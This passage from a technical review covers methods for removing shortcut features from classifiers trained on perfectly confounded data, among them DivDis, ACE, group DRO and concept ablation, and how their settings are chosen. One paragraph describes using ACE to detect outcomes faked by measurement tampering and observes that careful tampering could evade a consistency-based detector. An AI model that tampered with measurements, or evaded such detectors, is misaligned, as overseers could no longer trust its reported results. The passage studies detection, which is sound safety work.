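Comparing heads also helps find the images worth labeling. A common way to reduce labeling is to label only the images on which a single network is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this fails when the network has learned a shortcut, because it is then highly confident but wrong on a large region of inputs, which this method would never select.

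Choosing between the heads may not require target labels. On the images that place a digit next to a photograph, Grad-CAM maps showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, even for a training image that both heads labeled correctly. A person who knows that the photograph should decide the label can use one such map to pick the second head. This is the same knowledge that a region mask provides, but the person gives it once instead of for each image.

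### Group DRO and DivDis on the same confounded data

Lee and colleagues removed every counterexample from the training sets of the Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI benchmarks. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. They chose several pairs of attributes from it and used one attribute in each pair as the label and the other as the shortcut. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are the shortcut for contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in parentheses. Random guessing would score 50% on the first three tasks and 33.3% on MultiNLI.

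| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA: open mouth, shortcut lipstick | CelebA: attractive, shortcut smiling | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0 (60.5) | 57.0 (70.9) | 41.1 (73.1) | 22.8 (53.2) |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5 (44.6) | 51.2 (71.4) | 59.8 (78.7) | 40.5 (80.0) |
| Group DRO | 47.1 (55.6) | 59.3 (71.6) | 61.3 (71.6) | 39.8 (79.1) |
| DivDis | 82.4 (87.6) | 85.6 (90.8) | 68.5 (79.5) | 71.5 (79.9) |

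These are direct measurements of group DRO without counterexamples. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 7.0% to 47.1%, but the resulting network was close to guessing on all four groups. Half of the test images show a bird on its usual background. Since no group scored below 47.1% and the average was 55.6%, accuracy on those familiar images was at most 64%, whereas Rao and colleagues' unguided network got nearly 99% of them right. Just Train Twice's average accuracy was worse than guessing.

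The CelebA results are similar. Across four pairs of attributes, two of them not in the table, group DRO's average accuracy was within 1.5 points of ordinary training's. Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy almost entirely by moving errors between groups. DivDis raised average accuracy by about 20 points on two pairs and by 6 on a third.

DivDis did worse than group DRO on the remaining pair, in which wavy hair was the label and high cheekbones the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 67.1% for DivDis, 71.9% for ordinary training and 83.7% for group DRO. Ordinary training already reached 87.0% average accuracy, so hair was probably easier for the network to learn than cheekbones, and forcing the heads to differ then lowered worst-group accuracy.

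The MultiNLI test is not quite perfectly confounded. It has three labels, but the shortcut has only two values, so negation words can't determine the label in every case. This leaves some errors for reweighting to act on, which may be why both reweighting methods matched DivDis on average. They were still more than 30 points behind it in the worst group.

DivDis had more information than the other methods, so its lead doesn't show that it makes better use of the training set. In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two ordinary networks on Waterbirds and picked the better one in the same way, but worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%. Labels don't help much in choosing between networks if neither has learned to recognize birds. DivDis with four target labels also did better than last-layer retraining with 128, although only DivDis used the unlabeled images.

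### What the unlabeled images have to contain

The unlabeled data supply images from the cells that are empty in the training set. For Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues used the benchmark's original validation images, which include all four groups. The images of waterbirds on land aren't identified as such, but a bird head and a background head can make different predictions on them. In the example of the two hospitals, unlabeled scans of healthy patients from the hospital that supplied every pneumonia case would serve the same purpose.

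Such unlabeled data is easier to get than labeled counterexamples, but someone still has to find a source where the shortcut fails, which may require knowing what the shortcut is. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on chest X-rays in which a drain is often a sign of a collapsed lung, and they chose the unlabeled images so that half of them showed a drain. Even then, the chance of ranking a sick patient without a drain above a healthy one rose only from 71.7% to 73.7%.

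The proportion of counterexamples among the unlabeled images also matters. Benoit and colleagues compared DivDis with D-BAT, the method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which trains an ordinary network and then a second one to give different answers on the unlabeled images. If every unlabeled image is a counterexample, the right rule differs from the shortcut on all of them, so D-BAT's loss favors the right rule. If only half are, the right rule gives the same answers as the shortcut on the other half, and D-BAT's loss penalizes that agreement.

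DivDis has the opposite problem, because its loss can be high even when the two heads have learned exactly the right pair of rules, one for shape and one for shade. The loss is low when half of the images are counterexamples, because the mutual information between the heads is then zero. With 10% counterexamples, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. When all of the images are counterexamples, the heads always give opposite answers and the mutual information is 1 bit, as high as for two identical heads.

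Benoit and colleagues confirmed this on images that place digits next to photographs. D-BAT worked best when all the unlabeled images were counterexamples, and DivDis worked best when half were. Accuracy was up to 30 points lower at other proportions. It fell to chance for both methods as the unlabeled data also became perfectly confounded.

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, tried to avoid collecting target data. They trained an image generator on perfectly confounded images and stopped early, while it still produced new combinations of features. They then trained 100 networks to disagree on 3,000 generated images. Every network used the shortcut when trained without the disagreement term. Adding the term still left 89% to 96% of them using color to classify simple shapes, depending on how the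 researchers measured disagreement, and 77% to 98% using ethnicity to classify faces. Real images with the missing combinations gave similar but somewhat better results. A person needs only one good network out of the 100, but the method is far from removing the shortcut.

### Disagreement on a few images

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, assumed only a minimum for the proportion of unlabeled images on which the two rules differ, such as 10%, instead of an exact figure. In each batch, the method finds the images that the first head is most likely to label 0 and the second 1, and trains the heads to give those answers more confidently. It does the same for the reverse pair of answers. With a minimum of 10% and 64 unlabeled images in a batch, it selects three images for each pair of answers and leaves the other 58 alone.

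The correct pair of rules then has zero loss whenever each kind of disagreement is at least as common as assumed. Once the heads differ confidently on the selected images, the loss doesn't push them to differ on an image of a waterbird on water. Unlike D-BAT, the method therefore doesn't penalize a good classifier for agreeing with the shortcut on images where the shortcut is right.

Daniels and colleagues tested this on six perfectly confounded datasets of images, text and simple points, varying the true rate of disagreement from 10% to 100%. They scored each method on how well its heads learned both the intended rule and the shortcut. Assuming a minimum of 10% worked best when the true rate was 10%. Assuming a minimum of 50% worked best at 50% and above but did poorly below that, because it forced the heads to disagree on images where both rules give the same answer. ACE is therefore more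 tolerant than its predecessors, but a bad guess about the target data can still make it perform poorly.

ACE was also applied to language models that judge whether an outcome was really good or only measured as good. In the trusted training data the measurements are always accurate, so the two questions have the same answer in every example. In the unlabeled data, about 10% of the apparent successes are faked by tampering. Tampering only makes bad outcomes look good, so the head that answers "bad" when the two heads disagree must be the right one, and it can be chosen without labeling any examples. On one of two tasks, ACE came within one point of the best existing detector. That detector looks for measurements that contradict each other, which more careful tampering would avoid.

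### The choice of network still matters

Many pairs of rules can fit the training data and disagree elsewhere without either being the intended one. Benoit and colleagues prove that even a large set of such rules may contain no useful rule. Suppose two unlabeled images both have true label 0. Any two of the labelings (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) differ on at least half of the images, yet none of the three gets more than one image right. Their proof extends this to larger sets, with nearly twice as many rules as images and none better than guessing.

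These methods can work in practice because networks don't learn arbitrary labelings. Networks learn some features more readily than others, so the results depend on whether the intended feature is one they learn readily. On perfectly confounded Waterbirds and on photographs of household objects, Benoit and colleagues found gaps of 10 to 20 points between the best and second-best choice of network and pretraining. Accuracy on a standard image benchmark did not predict which choice would be best.

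More heads did not close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, even though Benoit and colleagues always counted the best head. Lee and colleagues found extra heads useful when the data held more than two predictive features. They used an existing dataset of grids of four small pictures, each of which was enough on its own to determine the label. With four heads, DivDis recovered the handwritten digit almost perfectly, but the best head for the hardest picture, a photograph, scored 53.4%, barely better than guessing, when 68.7% was possible.

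The best network also depends on the unlabeled data. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues changed only the unlabeled images. With one set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and a standard convolutional network 56.7%. With another set, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the convolutional network 77.0%. ACE does not remove this dependence. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that its heads may learn to disagree based on unrelated features.

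### Removing features inside a language model

A person can also choose between rules inside a single network by removing the internal features that belong to the wrong rule. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) tests this on the perfectly confounded biographies of male professors and female nurses, with a classifier that uses the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break this activity down into many separate features, so a person can inspect which ones the classifier relies on.

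The researchers found 67 features that accounted for the classifier's answers. For each one, a person looked at the passages of general text that activated it most and judged whether the feature was related to profession. The person rejected 55, including features that promote words associated with women. The researchers then set those 55 to zero and, in a further step, retrained the classifier on the same confounded biographies. They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the answer matched the gender of the biography's subject, so 50% means the classifier did not rely on gender.

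| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The retraining data in the last step contained no counterexamples, yet once the gender features were removed, the classifier learned from the same data to use profession. The information missing from that data came from a person's judgment and from general text, which is not limited to male professors and female nurses. When the researchers instead used the balanced set's gender labels to choose which 55 features to remove, worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%.

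The method depends on features that a person can understand. Single neurons did not work because almost none had a clear meaning. The autoencoders' features also leave out some of the network's activity, and a person inspecting the features would miss a shortcut stored there. *Decoding Dark Matter* marks this remaining activity separately in its own circuits for the same task.

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes unwanted concepts from the model's internal activity during training. Someone first identifies a direction $v$, of length 1, that represents an unwanted concept. The method then replaces each activity vector $h$ with $h - (h\cdot v)\,v$, so the model cannot use anything along that direction. In the two-feature example, removing the direction (0, 1) leaves only the core feature. As with the penalty on a hidden-layer direction, the direction has to isolate the shortcut, because removing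 the direction (1, 3) would reduce every training example to zero.

*Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, 2025) reports two tests in which the shortcut held throughout the training data. In the first, a model had to choose a pronoun by grammar and ignore the link between gender and profession, and concept ablation eliminated the shortcut completely. In the second, each prompt contained two questions and the model had to learn to ignore one of them. The method succeeded for 10 of 16 topic combinations. A later version, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, stresses that the technique needs no data from the target distribution, which DivDis and ACE require. However, the unwanted concept has to appear as a direction that someone can find and recognize.

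## How settings are chosen when validation data share the confound

Most of the methods so far have at least one adjustable setting, such as the strength of a penalty, the size of a perturbation or the number of passes through the data. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, which is labeled data they hold back from training. If the validation set comes from the same perfectly confounded source, this tends to favor settings that leave the shortcut in place.

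The two-feature classifier shows how this happens. Its training and validation examples are (1, 3) with label +1 and (−1, −3) with label −1, and a gradient penalty of strength $\lambda_1$ acts on the shortcut's weight. The table gives results for three values of $\lambda_1$, with the ordinary weight penalty $\lambda_2$ set to 0.01.

| $\lambda_1$ | Validation accuracy | Validation loss | Penalty term after training | Accuracy with the shortcut flipped |
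|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.009 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0% |
| 2.99 | 100% | 0.057 | 0.002 | 100% |

Validation accuracy is the same in every row. Validation loss rises with the penalty, so a researcher who picked the lowest loss would use no penalty.

Networks show a similar pattern. In the clothing experiment of Friedrich and colleagues, ordinary training had the highest accuracy of any method on the confounded training images (99.5%, compared with 98.7% for the gradient penalty), but it was far less accurate than the gradient penalty on the test images.

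When the validation data include counterexamples to the confound, researchers can select settings by worst-group accuracy. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, kept the three with the best worst-group validation accuracy, and ran each of those with three seeds. They report that a poor choice can lower worst-group test accuracy by over 70%, even within carefully chosen ranges. A perfectly confounded validation set has no counterexamples, so its worst-group accuracy is only the accuracy on the worst class, and a classifier that uses only the shortcut scores 100% on it.

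### Counterexamples in the validation set

Heo and colleagues avoided this problem on the half-image decoys. The training set contains no counterexamples, but every validation image is one, and they used the validation set to choose the settings.

Their sensitivity results show how much this choice can matter. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, for the gradient penalty combined with worst-case perturbations found by projected gradient descent.

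| Penalty strength | Perturbation limit | Average accuracy | Worst digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3 | 75.5 | 57.2 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 91.6 | 87.6 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 59.5 | 40.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 58.5 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 95.1 | 91.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 95.4 | 92.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 93.8 | 86.3 |

Average accuracy ranges from 58.5% to 97.5% across the eleven settings. Eight of them give more than 91%, so Heo and colleagues' description of the results as "broadly stable" is fair if the right range is already known. The other three nearly switch off either the penalty or the perturbations. Choosing settings by accuracy on confounded validation images could easily favor those three, because a network that still uses the decoy would label the images correctly.

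Each method is more sensitive to its settings when used alone. With perturbations alone, average accuracy was 16.5% at a limit of 0.0001, 74.6% at 2 and 57.0% at 5.

However, selecting settings on counterexamples cannot explain most of the gain. Heo and colleagues also chose the learning rate, weight penalty and initialization that gave ordinary training its best validation accuracy, but it still reached only 15.1% on the test images. For interval bounds, they usually took the largest perturbation limit at which training converged, a rule that needs no counterexamples. When they combined interval bounds with the gradient penalty, they fixed the penalty strength at 1, and the combination reached 96.9%.

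The masks could also have been used to make the validation images. Each mask marks the whole decoy, so a program could cut the decoy out of one image and paste it into an image of another digit. But the same program could make training images, and there would be good reason to train on those too.

None of the skin images that Heo and colleagues used for training, validation or testing show a malignant lesion with a patch. They replaced the backgrounds in the plant test photographs, but do not say whether they did the same for the validation photographs.

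### What the other studies used

Friedrich and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the one with the highest test accuracy. They describe no separate validation set. Reusing the test set normally makes results look slightly too good, but that effect should be small with 10,000 test images and accuracies near 99%. The random shades of the test squares matter more, because they mean the penalty strength was chosen using counterexamples to the confound. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner may have no such data.

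The chosen strengths varied widely between datasets. For the gradient penalty they were 10 on digits and 100 on clothing, while for HINT they were 1,000 and 0.1. A strength that works on one dataset therefore does not reliably work on another, even when the squares are the same. The gradient penalty was the method least sensitive to its strength.

Jung and colleagues took most of their settings from earlier papers and do not name a validation set or a selection rule. They also do not explain how they chose the translator's reconstruction weight and training length for the digits. They could have chosen these by looking at the translated images alone, but they could also have used test accuracy.

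The stopping time is also unclear, because the main results do not specify which pass through the data they come from. An appendix gives accuracy after the last pass, and the table compares the two sets of figures for training without counterexamples.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, both places | Generated examples, main results | Generated examples, last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 12.5 | 96.2 | 96.0 |
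| Corrupted photographs | 16.1 | 28.4 | 31.2 |
| Faces | 37.9 | 48.8 | 42.8 |

For the corrupted photographs, the main results are lower than the last-pass figures from the same runs, so the main results cannot have come from the pass with the best test accuracy. Using the last-pass figures instead hardly changes the digit result, but it reduces the gain on faces from 10.9 points to 4.9.

### Balancing the two losses

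Ross and colleagues recommend setting the gradient penalty's strength, $\lambda_1$, without counterexamples by raising it until the penalty term is about as large as the prediction loss. A much smaller penalty can leave the masks with little effect on training, while a much larger one makes the prediction loss negligible, and the network does no better than guessing. In most of their experiments, the two terms had similar sizes at $\lambda_1 = 1000$.

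Their evidence is a single plot of test accuracy against penalty strength. Accuracy was highest where the initial values of the two terms were similar, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. Friedrich and colleagues offer some indirect support, since they had trouble training networks when the two terms differed greatly in size and presume that similar sizes help. Some of their other penalties needed strengths of 100,000 or more because the terms themselves were so small.

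The rule has an advantage over copying a strength from another study because it adjusts to the scale of the inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same network function has gradients 255 times smaller and a penalty term about 65,000 times smaller. Balancing the terms compensates for this difference.

The comparison has to come early in training, because balancing the final values would lead to a penalty that is too weak. When the two-feature classifier is trained with $\lambda_1 = 0.04$, its final penalty term (0.024) nearly equals its prediction loss (0.026), yet it gets every flipped example wrong. With $\lambda_1 = 2.99$, it gets them all right, but its final penalty term is 25 times smaller than its prediction loss because the penalty has already removed most of the shortcut's weight.

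Initial values also cause problems, because they depend on how the network's weights start out and because a network that has already learned the shortcut starts with a prediction loss near zero. Friedrich and colleagues ran into difficulties in that second situation, when they switched on a penalty after 50 passes of ordinary training.

Balancing also cannot help when a penalty is inadequate at every strength. On the half-image decoys, Heo and colleagues list results for the gradient penalty alone at six strengths from 5 to 1,000, and none exceeds 64.1%. Balancing does not help choose a perturbation limit or a stopping time either.

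### Attribution inside the masked region

Another option is to choose the network that appears to use the masked region least. Friedrich and colleagues measure this with a "wrong reason" score. They take a map of the pixels that support the network's answer, discard negative values and rescale the rest to between 0 and 1. The score is the share of masked pixels whose value exceeds a threshold. They suggest setting the threshold to the average pixel value over all the maps. Computing the score requires masks but no counterexamples.

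The table gives the scores on clothing under three ways of making the map, with test accuracy for comparison. All figures are percentages, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 | 89.4 |
| Edited copies | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 | 87.7 |
| Influence-function penalty | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 | 87.6 |
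| Grad-CAM penalty | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 | 78.6 |
| CDEP | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 76.7 |
| Ordinary training | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 58.3 |
| HINT | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 | 58.2 |

As with the digits, a network can look corrected under the explanation method used in its training penalty but much less so under another. The Grad-CAM penalty lowered the Grad-CAM score from 34.8% to 4.6%, but the LIME score only from 57.6% to 38.1%. A researcher who selected by Grad-CAM score would choose this network, although its accuracy is almost 11 points lower than that of the network trained with the gradient penalty.

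None of the methods penalizes LIME maps, and ranking them by LIME score gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by test accuracy. This suggests choosing settings with an explanation method that was not used in training. The evidence is limited because the table compares different methods instead of different strengths of one penalty. On digits, the two rankings matched less closely, and the most accurate method had only the fourth-lowest LIME score.

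The scores also have no obvious target value. The network trained with the gradient penalty has a LIME score of 27.4%, although it is as accurate as one trained without squares. On skin images, scores from different explanation methods can change in opposite directions. With CDEP, the Grad-CAM score for the patch fell from 35.2% to 5.4%, while the LIME score rose from 63.6% to 67.4%.

### Accuracy after altering the region

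A more direct check is to change the masked region of each validation image, keep the label and measure accuracy. This tests the network's predictions instead of an explanation of them, but the result depends on the size of the change. Heo and colleagues added noise at three strengths to the backgrounds of their plant photographs. The table gives the percent accuracy on the worse of the two classes.

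| Method | Weak noise | Medium noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.5 | 38.1 | 22.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 66.1 | 53.4 | 34.8 |
| Gradient penalty and projected gradient descent | 67.2 | 60.6 | 50.8 |

With weak noise, both corrected networks do better than the uncorrected one, but the 1.1-point gap between the two corrected networks is smaller than the variation between runs, so they can't be ranked. With strong noise, the gap is 16 points. A small change may leave most of the shortcut readable, for the same reason that perturbation training fails when its limit is too small.

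Replacing the masked region with one from another class is a stricter test than filling it with noise, because it makes the shortcut misleading. The swap is easy when the shortcut is a gray square in a corner. In photographs, the pasted region can leave visible edges that a network might respond to. Both tests also miss any part of the shortcut outside the mask.

### Accuracy on counterfactual examples

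If the shortcut doesn't occupy its own region of the image, a generator can edit the validation images instead, but the training and validation edits may share a flaw. Suppose the shortcut has two parts, so that an example with label +1 is (1, 3, 3), and the generator flips only the first part, giving (1, −3, 3). Training on the original and the edited copy pushes the weights in the direction (1, 0, 3). The resulting classifier gets every edited validation image right, because the generator never changes the last feature. But it misclassifies (1, −3, −3), where both parts flip, with a margin of 1 − 9 = −8.

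Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses a different measure to choose which training round to keep. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* calls it feedback accuracy. It is the share of edited validation images in which the teacher finds that the core feature changed, so it is low for a classifier that relies on the shortcut. The validation images can be perfectly confounded because the outside information comes from the teacher.

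In most of the paper's experiments, the teacher was a network that had learned from counterexamples, so counterexamples also influenced the choice of round. Using a human teacher would avoid this. The paper does not report how closely feedback accuracy follows true accuracy, or how group DRO and last-layer retraining were tuned for comparison.

Feedback accuracy can also be too high when a classifier uses both features. A classifier with weights (1, 2) on the core feature and the shortcut gives the wrong answer whenever the shortcut is flipped. The smallest edit that changes its answer for the input (1, 3) moves the input to just past (−0.4, 0.2). The core feature has changed sign, so a teacher who checks only that feature would accept the edit. An editor that changes as few features as possible would lower only the shortcut, from 3 to just below −0.5, and the teacher would reject the edit.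 The paper's preferred editing method aims for such sparse changes, which matter both for choosing the round and for making useful training images.
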